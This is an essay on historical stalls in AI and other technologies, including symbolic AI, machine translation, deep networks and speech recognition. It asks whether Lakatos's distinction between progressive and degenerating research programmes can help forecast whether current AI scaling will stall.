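For three decades most AI research was symbolic. Programmers represented facts as symbols, such as logical formulas, and wrote explicit rules for drawing conclusions from them. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of an address that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957 and wrote with Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. They said that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, which amounts to a forecast of general AI.

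They had only a handful of demonstrations. One program could tell a written O from an A, another played checkers fairly well, and their own program found proofs in logic. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few", according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints much of the address. The mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to say that machines think and learn without defining those words, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten.

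### Combinatorial explosion

Symbolic programs solved problems by searching through sequences of steps. If each step offers b choices, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) involves about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead involves more than 2 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further, because two more moves multiply the number of sequences by about 1,225. Pruning helps a good deal in chess, but the number of sequences to search still grows exponentially.

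In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an expert in fluid dynamics, to review AI as an outsider. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found disappointment throughout the field and gave one general cause, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion quickly cancelled out any benefit from faster computers. This fits the definition of a barrier, since more of the same input did not help. Programs succeeded only when programmers supplied extensive human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from a laboratory instrument's readings.

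John McCarthy, who named AI, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Simon and Newell used the word in their title, which supports his account. Researchers therefore foresaw this barrier, but forecasters overrated heuristics as a remedy. McCarthy admitted that some people had been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. He also criticised inventors of general schemes for intelligence who had published dates on the assumption that their scheme would work.

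Lighthill's pessimism was not much more reliable. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another obstacle in 1969, thirteen years after the conference that launched AI as a field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with an example. Suppose a program stores the facts that an object is red and is in the house. Its two rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object gives it the new position. Somebody paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because it has no rule that moving an object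 leaves its colour unchanged.

If a programmer writes a rule for each thing that an action does not change, a program that covers 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000 such rules. They could be replaced by a single rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it has, but this rule cannot be expressed in ordinary logic, in which a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers invented logics that allow exceptions, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these gave absurd answers to a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits and fires. By the late 1990s logicians had satisfactory solutions.

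Philosophers saw the wider problem of how a machine that knows millions of facts can tell which of them matter to what it is doing. Daniel Dennett called this a deep problem that generations of philosophers had failed to notice. But the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had raised it in 1958, when McCarthy presented his first proposal for a program with common sense. In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel said the decisive question was how the machine would pick out the facts it needed as premises. He thought this was many orders of magnitude harder than the problems Newell and Simon had solved.

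The narrow version of the frame problem comes closest to an unforeseen barrier in the history of symbolic AI, since nobody seems to have stated it when Simon and Newell made their forecasts. But it probably wasn't what held the field back, because symbolic AI did not recover after logicians solved it. The wider version, how to decide which facts are relevant, mattered more, and nobody ever found rules for doing that. Today's language models choose relevant facts fairly well without such rules because they learned from examples.

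### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s researchers drew the same lesson from DENDRAL as Lighthill had, and built "expert systems", programs containing hundreds or thousands of rules that specialists dictated. Some made money. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out which components each order needed. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff had to change about half of them every year.

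The programs also failed abruptly outside their subject, a weakness that researchers called brittleness. MYCIN, a Stanford program, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections. McCarthy pointed out that, given a patient with cholera in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria and drugs but left out basic knowledge about keeping a patient alive.

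In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the most determined attempt to remedy this, a project called Cyc to write down common sense. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules, had taken more than a thousand person-years, and was still far from general AI. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the DENDRAL work, had already called knowledge acquisition a bottleneck in 1977, before the boom in expert systems, so companies that invested in the 1980s could have known about it.

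### The box in the pen

The most accurate early warning came from machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, responded with the example of Little John, who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Here "pen" means a playpen.

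A reader understands at once that "pen" in "The box was in the pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens. No dictionary or grammar contains this fact. Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he considered "utterly chimerical". A stored list of facts would not be enough, because someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without limit. The machine would have to infer such facts when it needed them. Bar-Hillel added that, to his knowledge, nobody had made this point about machine translation before.

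Bar-Hillel also attributed people's earlier confidence to what he called the 80% fallacy. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations if many of its words have two or more meanings. A program that settles all but four words, leaving three options for each, reduces the number to 3⁴ = 81, and the job looks nearly finished. But the last four words may take many times more effort than the first sixteen, because they depend on knowledge of the world.

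In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences known as ALPAC reached a similarly gloomy conclusion, and most American funding for machine translation stopped. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, recalls that adding knowledge of grammar and meaning had not produced the improvements people expected. Bar-Hillel's prediction held for decades. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, put machine translation's share of the world market at no more than 5% and judged the main obstacle to be the same as it had been 35 years earlier.

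Researchers were already finding a way around this problem. From the 1990s they gave computers large collections of translated text and let them estimate the likeliest translation. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, illustrate this with the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A statistical system can translate "duck" without any information about how footballs injure people. When "football" occurs nearby, French translators will usually have rendered "duck" with the verb for stooping rather than the noun for the bird, and the system copies them. Warren Weaver, an early champion of machine translation, had suggested in 1949 that the surrounding words could settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel had replied that this worked only for intelligent readers.

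Neural networks then took the same approach much further. Farrell reports that two well-known translation engines give plausible versions of the sentence about the pen, but he denies that this proves Bar-Hillel wrong, because John might live on a farm and keep his toys in a sheep pen. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) still called ambiguous words an open challenge. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects examples that strong systems get wrong, including a Latin oracle that promises a soldier either a safe return or death in war, depending on where the reader pauses. Most models translate only one of the two meanings, which is a far subtler mistake than confusing a playpen with a fountain pen.

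Bar-Hillel described a real obstacle and was right about it for more than thirty years, but he was wrong to say that no imaginable program could overcome it. He assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia, and did not consider that a machine might acquire the knowledge in it by training on text.

### Chess and the AI winters

An AI winter is a fall in funding and confidence, and the technology may keep improving through one. Some people who extrapolate trends in AI object that the winters don't show up in a graph of chess strength. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from human beginner to superhuman, and they improved throughout. The program Mac Hack had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of about 1,400 to 1,500 in 1967, and Belle reached about 2,250, the level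 of a master, in 1983. That is an average gain of roughly 50 points a year over a period that includes the whole first winter. Yearly figures from Our World in Data (2026) begin only in 1985, but they cover the second winter, during which Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Chess is a favourable example, though. Faster computers make a chess program stronger by letting it search more moves, and computers kept getting faster regardless of AI budgets. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of recent progress in computer chess to hardware and the rest to better algorithms. McCarthy had bet £250 that a computer would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978, and lost. In 1973 he expected that master-level play would probably need programs that could represent patterns and "chess ideas". That barrier turned out not to exist, since Belle reached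 master level in 1983 mostly by searching very fast on special hardware.

He was more accurate about Go, where he thought such abilities were essential. A Go player has about 250 choices per move, compared with 35 in chess, and Go programs remained weak for decades, a long stall that chess programs did not have. They improved quickly after 2006, when programmers began to judge positions by playing out many random games. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks to recognise promising patterns, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

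Chess programs kept improving despite funding cuts, but this doesn't show that symbolic AI was making progress on language or common sense. Funding can also end after a success. In 1971 the US defence research agency now called DARPA began a five-year programme in speech recognition. In 1976 a system called Harpy met the programme's main goal, understanding sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words with few errors, and the agency ended the programme. In Britain, Lighthill's report destroyed confidence in AI for almost a decade, although he had supported research on automation and on the nervous system. Counting AI winters, the periods when funding and confidence fell, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often capability stalls.

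### Deep networks that would not train

Neural networks had an even earlier boom. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns, and the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with several layers can, but no method for training them was widely known at the time.

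In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This revived enthusiasm for neural networks. Networks with one or two hidden layers learned useful things, but adding more layers usually made them learn worse, although it was natural to expect an improvement.

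Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out the main reason in 1991. Backpropagation passes the error signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it at each one. In a simplified network with one unit per layer, the signal that reaches the first of n layers has a size of about

(w·s)ⁿ

where w is a typical weight and s is the slope of the unit's response curve, the function that turns its input into its output. The curve most people used then was an S-shape whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, a signal passing through ten layers shrinks to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth. The early layers hardly receive any correction, so they hardly learn. If w·s is more than 1, the signal explodes instead, and at 1.5 it grows more than 600 million times over fifty layers. Only a narrow range of values in between allows deep networks to learn.

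Hochreiter's thesis was in German and few people read it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a similar analysis in English in 1994. By then many researchers were losing interest in neural networks and moving to methods with firmer mathematics. Mathematicians had also proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can in principle approximate any continuous function, which made depth look unnecessary. The theorem does not show how many units the layer would need or whether training would find the right weights.

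Several changes removed the obstacle. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a design for networks that process sequences, in which the error signal can travel back over many steps without shrinking. In 2006 Hinton and colleagues trained deep networks one layer at a time to give them good initial weights. Around 2010 researchers found that they could often skip this stage by choosing the initial weights more carefully and using a response curve with a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs, so that active units no longer shrank the signal. Kunihiko Fukushima had used that curve in 1969.

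More computing power and data mattered at least as much. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues set an accuracy record on handwritten digits with a deep network trained by ordinary backpropagation, using the older S-shaped activation function. They trained it on a graphics chip and distorted the training images to make more of them. Hinton later said that in the 1980s the labelled data sets had been thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. If so, neural networks stalled partly because they lacked data and computing power, rather than because of a barrier in the method. Nobody in 1995 could tell which it was, because nobody could run the experiment.

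The best entries in the ImageNet contest, which tests whether programs can identify the objects in photographs, had error rates of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered an eight-layer network that they had trained on two graphics cards in under a week. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. A forecaster who extended the previous trend would not have expected that error rate until several years later.

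A related obstacle appeared in 2015 and lasted only months. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on, although vanishing signals were no longer the cause. They added shortcuts that let each group of layers make a small change to its input instead of building a new output from scratch. With these they trained a 152-layer network and won that year's contest. By 2015 the field had plenty of money, chips and people, and an unexpected obstacle that might have lasted a decade in 1990 made little difference to anyone's forecast.

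### Speech recognition

Speech recognition has the best record of any of these cases, because researchers measured it on shared tests. Since the late 1980s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations in which competing systems transcribe the same recordings. The measure is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it missed, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words spoken.

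In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Bell Labs stopped its work on the subject for several years. The hidden Markov model revived the field. It treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each roughly a piece of a speech sound, which produce slices of audio about a hundredth of a second long. Systems estimated how well each slice fitted each state by comparing it with that state's mixture of bell curves, then found the most likely sequence of words.

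The hardest standard test was Switchboard, a set of recordings of strangers chatting on the telephone. The best systems had an error rate of about 43% in 1995, 19% in 2000 and 15% in 2004, so the rate halved about every six years. People transcribing similar recordings get about 5% wrong. In 1997 Bill Gates predicted that within ten years speech would be a standard way to operate a computer.

Researchers using hidden Markov models then made little progress for the rest of the decade, though part of the plateau is a gap in the record, since NIST largely stopped testing English telephone speech after 2004. In 1997, 2003 and 2009, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield asked speech researchers when they expected the field to reach various milestones. The expected dates moved later by about as many years as had passed between surveys. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared that accuracy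 had flatlined in 2001 and that the field had died unnoticed.

Specialists had foreseen the stall in speech recognition. The hidden Markov model assumes that, given the state, each slice of sound is independent of its neighbours, which speech scientists knew to be false. In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued in "Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates" that the field had tuned its method so well that any new idea would do worse at first, and that researchers would have to tolerate higher errors to make progress. Bourlard and Morgan had been using neural networks to score the slices of sound since about 1990, but with small networks and little computing power, they could not persuade most of their colleagues to switch.

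In 2011 a group at Microsoft did much the same thing with a deep network. When both systems were trained on the same 309 hours of telephone speech, the older one had an error rate of 27.4% and the deep-network system had 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to reach 18.6%. Microsoft reported error rates of 5.9% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017, close to its estimates of human performance.

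The earlier trend, extended from 2004, would have reached 5.1% in about 2014. The recordings differ from test to test, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the plateau delayed progress by about three years. Someone who extended the trend in 2004 and ignored everything that happened next would have made a better forecast than Fortner, who wrote a year before the breakthrough and had seen much more of the stall.

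### Five stalls compared

The table sets these three cases beside fusion power and processor speed.

| Case | Forecast and its evidence | What stopped progress | Described beforehand? | Length of stall | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Control within 20 years (1955), by analogy with fission | Instabilities and rapid loss of heat | Partly. The theory was in print, but only insiders knew how serious it was | About 13–16 years | The tokamak (1968) |
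| Clock speed | 10 GHz by 2005–10, from a long trend and a good theory | Leakage current | Yes, in 1974 | Since about 2004 | Nothing. Chipmakers went round it with many cores |
| Symbolic AI | Chess champion within 10 years (1957), from a few demonstrations | Combinatorial explosion, choosing relevant facts, and the cost of hand-coded knowledge | Mostly. The narrow frame problem was not | About 30 years in translation; never ended for hand-coded common sense | A rival approach, learning from data |
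| Deep neural networks | More layers would learn more (after 1986), from success with small networks | Vanishing signals, too little data and computing power | Not in 1986, but by 1991 | About 20 years | Better response curves and starting weights, graphics chips, large data sets |
| Speech recognition | Standard way to use a computer within 10 years (1997), from falling error rates | Limits of the hidden Markov model | Yes, by 1996 | About 7–10 years | Deep neural networks (2011) |

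Most of these obstacles were described before the stall or early in it, but the table makes the right warnings look easier to pick out than they would have been. Once people know what stopped a field, they can usually find someone who warned about it, and they forget the specialists who warned of something else. Lighthill was wrong about handwriting and McCarthy about chess, though each was an expert or had consulted experts.

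Like the tokamak, Fukushima's response curve and the use of neural networks to score speech existed for at least a decade before most of the field adopted them.

The three AI stalls also ended the same way. Neural networks with more data and faster chips ended the stall in speech recognition, replaced symbolic methods in translation and made deep networks useful. That is a good record for the current path, but it counts as roughly one success rather than three, and it doesn't show that the same remedy will work on future barriers. If neural networks stall, no rival seems to be as advanced as neural networks were in 2005, when Bourlard and Morgan's method had been working on a small scale for fifteen years.

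### The selection problem

All five cases are included because they stalled, so they can't show how often fields stall. A table of five technologies that kept improving for decades, such as solar panels, batteries, DNA sequencing, computer memory and chess programs, would be just as accurate and would give the opposite impression.

The choice also distorts other columns. Famous stalls are mostly long, because people soon forget short ones, such as the eight months in 2015 when image recognition was stuck on very deep networks. So the typical stall is probably shorter than the table suggests. The cases also have known causes, which makes them look more predictable than stalls in general. Nobody can fill in the third column for a field where researchers are still stuck and don't know why, and an unforeseen barrier is most likely to be in a field like that.

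The choice of cases is also biased against critics of the current path. Four of the five cases ended in some kind of success, and people are more likely to tell the story of a stall if it ended in a breakthrough. Technologies that stalled and then disappeared, such as passenger airships, rarely appear in discussions of whether AI progress will stall.

To estimate how often trends stop, a researcher would have to choose fields by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then follow all of them. For example, the rule could be to include every technology with a published performance trend in 1980.

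## Progressive and degenerating research programmes

Some speech researchers saw signs of trouble in their field's main method several years before progress stalled. If fields usually show such signs before they stall, forecasters could look for them in AI now, without guessing what the barrier will be. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how to tell a healthy line of research from one in decline.

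Lakatos wanted a test that would separate science from pseudoscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he also wanted Soviet Marxism, which he had once helped to impose on Hungary, to fail that test. He was judging past science and did not try to forecast, which limits what forecasters can take from him.

### Hard core and protective belt

Lakatos (1978) argued in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, which reprints his main 1970 essay, that good scientists rarely give up a theory once an experiment contradicts it, because every theory faces contrary evidence from the start. He was answering Popper, who had argued that they should. Newton, for example, could not properly explain even the Moon's motion when he published his theory of gravitation.

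Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its hard core is the set of assumptions that researchers agree not to question, which for Newton's followers were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Other assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how much the air bends starlight, form a protective belt around it. When an observation conflicts with a prediction, researchers change the belt. They also have a rough plan for improving it, called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed Sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and finally let them pull on one another. He knew each version was false and had a rough idea of what would replace it.

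Researchers can save any hard core by changing the protective belt often enough, so Lakatos set conditions on the changes. He considered a series of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃, ..., in which each theory deals with some difficulty in the previous theory while keeping its successes.

- The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible.
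- It is empirically progressive if observers confirm some of these predictions.
- It is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if it does not.

Lakatos required each step in a research programme to make a new prediction, but these predictions only had to be confirmed now and then. He later added that the changes must follow from the programme's plan, so a programme that makes successful predictions through unconnected patches is also degenerating.

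### Neptune and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than it should. The modern figure for the excess is 43 seconds of arc a century, about a hundredth of a degree. He again proposed unseen matter, now close to the Sun, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan. Several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 seconds from general relativity, without adjusting anything to fit.

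Le Verrier had twice proposed an unseen planet, and both times he had told astronomers where to look. Both proposals were theoretically progressive, and only observation showed that one was right and the other wrong. In 1860 an astronomer applying Lakatos's test would have called the programme progressive and, with Neptune in mind, probably expected someone to find Vulcan. For 56 years Mercury's orbit was one unsolved puzzle among many, and physicists came to see it as a refutation of Newton only after Einstein had explained it. Lakatos held that this is normal, because scientists refute a theory only when they have a better one. On his account, a better theory explains what the old one explained and makes new predictions, some of which observers have confirmed.

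### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticised symbolic AI since 1965, and by 1992 he thought the argument was over. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the new edition of his best-known book, he called symbolic AI "a paradigm case of what philosophers of science call a degenerating research program" (Dreyfus, 1992). He claimed that it had reached a dead end and that nobody had a reason to think it could succeed, though he didn't claim to have proved it impossible.

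Dreyfus credited the idea to Lakatos but described it loosely. In his version, a programme starts with impressive results in a narrow area, and researchers try to extend them. If they keep failing to solve important problems, the programme stagnates, and they leave once they have a better option. This account fits symbolic AI well, but it omits Lakatos's central question of whether each change to a programme led to new predictions.

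Dreyfus saw that critics could dismiss his verdict as reflecting a passing mood among researchers, so he tried to show separately that Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense, would fail. He argued that people find it easier to pick out what is relevant when they know more about a situation, whereas a program with more stored facts has more to search through. That argument gave him a reason to expect failure, and the label "degenerating" added little to it.

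He also quoted Newell and Simon's defence of symbolic AI. They had written that the main evidence for their view was negative, because nobody had put forward a specific rival account of how intelligence might work. This is the No Alternatives Argument, although neural networks had been an alternative since the 1950s. The defence lost its force when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

In the same introduction, Dreyfus thought it likely that the neural network approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". He objected that a network may learn something other than what its designer intended. He told a story of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees, until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. He suspected that a network would have to share the brain's size, structure and initial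 connections to generalise as people do. Twenty years later, a network with none of these won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. So Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, which was already in decline, but wrong about neural networks, which had hardly begun to grow. Lakatos had advised leniency towards young programmes because they may need decades to show results.

### The hard core of the current path

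The hard core of the current path is the assumption that general learning methods improve predictably with scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave it a mathematical form. They measured a language model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it falls with computing power C roughly as

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%. This rule held over many powers of ten, but it doesn't predict which abilities will come with a lower loss, or whether they will add up to general AI.

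Researchers soon used such rules to predict results nobody had yet seen. In 2022 a group at DeepMind refitted them and concluded that developers were building networks too large and training them on too little text. The group predicted that a network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, trained on more text with the same computing power, would do better than its largest network, which had 280 billion. It trained the smaller network, which did do better. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of its GPT-4 model from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Both are progressive steps by Lakatos's standard, and the DeepMind result is the better example because it went against what most developers were doing.

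Since 2020 developers have also made four changes to the recipe, each in response to something that scale alone had not fixed.

**Human feedback.** A network trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, and OpenAI's researchers found that larger networks were not inherently better at doing what users wanted. They asked people to rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its scores to train the first. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a network with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also followed some instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the feedback data, which Lakatos would credit as a new fact. But the method came from earlier work on simulated robots and video games, not from the scaling rules, so by his stricter rule it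 was a successful patch.

**Longer reasoning.** In January 2022 researchers at Google showed that models solved far more word problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. The benefit appeared only in very large models, and small ones often did worse when prompted this way. The result supported the belief in scale, but nobody had derived it before the experiments.

**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** In September 2024 OpenAI combined long reasoning with training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The resulting model, o1, solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used in this training and with the time the model spent on each problem. OpenAI could now scale both, and the obvious prediction was that doing so would improve results.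 Its next model, o3, scored about 97% three months later.

**Agents.** Models that passed examinations still could not finish long jobs, so developers turned them into agents. In March 2025 METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour and the doubling time at about seven months. Extended to November 2026, that trend gives a horizon of about seven hours. The actual horizon was about a working week, more than five times as long, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Growth remained exponential, as the trend predicted, but was much faster.

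### Progressive or degenerating?

The case for calling the programme progressive rests mainly on results that most people thought improbable a few years earlier. The most dramatic is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, because nobody in 2020 could have expected it from a rule about predicting text. The developers also have something like a positive heuristic, since when gains from one input slow, they look for another that they can increase and measure. No rival approach has explained the successes of large networks and then gone further, which Lakatos required before anyone could call a programme refuted.

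A critic can reply that the word "scale" has changed meaning. In 2020 it meant larger networks and more text. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told researchers that this kind of training would end because the supply of text was not growing. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at that point. It solved about 37% of the problems in the mathematics contest, while a much smaller reasoning model solved 87%. Developers kept the hard core by changing what they scaled. If they can always switch to a new input when the old one disappoints, no result could count against the claim that AI improves with scale. Lakatos disapproved of saving a theory by reinterpreting its words.

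The critic can add that many of the confirmations are repetitive. Lakatos gave no credit for one more white swan to someone who already believed that all swans are white. Smooth gains over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power were a surprise in the early 2020s, when many researchers expected the gains to level off, but one more doubling of the time horizon in 2027 would surprise few people.

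For work that a computer can check, the case that the programme is progressive is stronger than the case that it is degenerating. The change to reinforcement learning led to predictions that came true within months, and to achievements far beyond the contest problems on which OpenAI first demonstrated it. The progressive case is much weaker for work that is hard to check. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people did not prefer the new reasoning model to its predecessor for some ordinary writing tasks. In 2026 METR's staff still found none of the models' designs for new tests useful, and no published rule predicts when that will change. A forecast of general AI covers both kinds of work, so a good record on one supports only part of the forecast.

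### What the verdict is worth

Calling a programme "progressive" would help a forecaster only if progressive programmes were less likely to stall soon afterwards. The table shows how a fair-minded observer at the time might have judged five of the cases already described.

| Programme | Likely verdict at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian astronomy, 1860 | Progressive, because of Neptune | No Vulcan, but continued success elsewhere |
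| Symbolic AI, 1970 | Progressive | A stall in language and common sense |
| Neural networks, 1970 | Degenerating | Revival in the 1980s and dominance after 2012 |
| Processor clock speed, 2000 | Progressive, because Dennard's rules kept working | A stall within about four years |
| Speech recognition, 1996 | Beginning to degenerate | About eight more years of improvement, then a stall |

These cases show that such verdicts can fail in both directions, but not how often they fail, because the cases are famous for their surprises. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, argues that symbolic AI and neural networks looked equally promising in the early 1960s and that both had serious unrecognised problems, yet by 1970 network researchers had almost no money or influence. Symbolic researchers believed they had won because they were on the right track, which the paper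 calls a "retrospective illusion".

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that Lakatos needed to supply criteria that scientists could use at the time. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, added that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so the standards have practical force only with a time limit. Lakatos set no limit, and Feyerabend concluded that the standards were merely "verbal ornaments".

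Lakatos accepted that people can be wise only after the event. He thought it rational to stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, provided that its supporters admitted its poor record. But he also thought that journal editors should refuse their papers and foundations should refuse them money. Something similar happened to Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, who lost his funding and had trouble publishing. If funders had fully followed Lakatos's advice in 1970, they would have denied money to neural networks, the approach that now leads AI.

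Lakatos also warned that nobody can predict how a programme will grow, because it may lead to useful theories that no one can foresee. He came to reject the idea that programmes have a natural saturation point. On this view, forecasters can't use a programme's age to predict when it will stall, or treat a good record as a guarantee of further progress.

The method is also difficult to apply to engineering. Lakatos gave a programme no credit for explaining a chance discovery afterwards. But when German researchers discovered a better way of confining plasma by chance in 1982, fusion machines improved just as much as if someone had predicted it. AI developers can likewise benefit from tricks they do not understand. Timeline forecasts are about AI products, which may improve even while the developers' explanations degenerate.

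### The warning signs it suggests

Lakatos's method still has one advantage over a list of obstacles, because its signs come from the effects of a barrier. Researchers may have to patch their methods more often, for smaller returns, before anyone can explain why. A forecaster could watch three things in AI:

- Developers' predictions before a training run begin to miss, as OpenAI's did not for GPT-4.
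- Gains on the tasks used in training stop carrying over to tasks that developers did not train for. The gap between benchmark results and OpenAI's internal work, which Naam put at a factor of 33, would then keep widening.
- Developers have to find new inputs to scale more and more often, and each one yields less.

The value of such signs depends on how often they appear in healthy fields. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a stall will begin within three years, and that the signs appear in half of the fields about to stall and 20% of the others. Seeing the signs would raise the chance to 38%, and not seeing them would lower it to 14%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example suggests that the signs justify only a moderate adjustment.

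Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. Lakatos insisted that the scores of rival programmes be publicly displayed at all times, but the leading laboratories publish few of the predictions they make before training, and even fewer of those that fail. A complete record might still give no warning of an abrupt barrier. Chip designers were still getting faster processors from Dennard scaling shortly before leakage current ended those gains.

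The signs are even less useful for predicting unforeseen advances. In 1970, a forecaster looking for a promising rival to symbolic AI would have dismissed neural networks as a failure. Today's neglected approaches may look just as unpromising, so their poor results are little reason to give an unforeseen advance a negligible probability.

### Forecasting without a paradigm

Kuhn's own account starts from the paradigm, a shared set of methods and model solutions that researchers use to choose which problems to work on. In *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), a review of Kuhn's book, the blogger and *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander compares a field without a paradigm to a popular caricature of philosophy, in which Kantians, Aristotelians and Lockeans disagree and an advance that excites one school means little to the others.

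AI forecasters, unlike AI developers, don't seem to have a paradigm in this sense. Some survey experts, others run prediction markets, and others model computing power or extend trends. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They describe forecasting methods as immature because forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check their calibration against and few independent tests of the influential models. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years.

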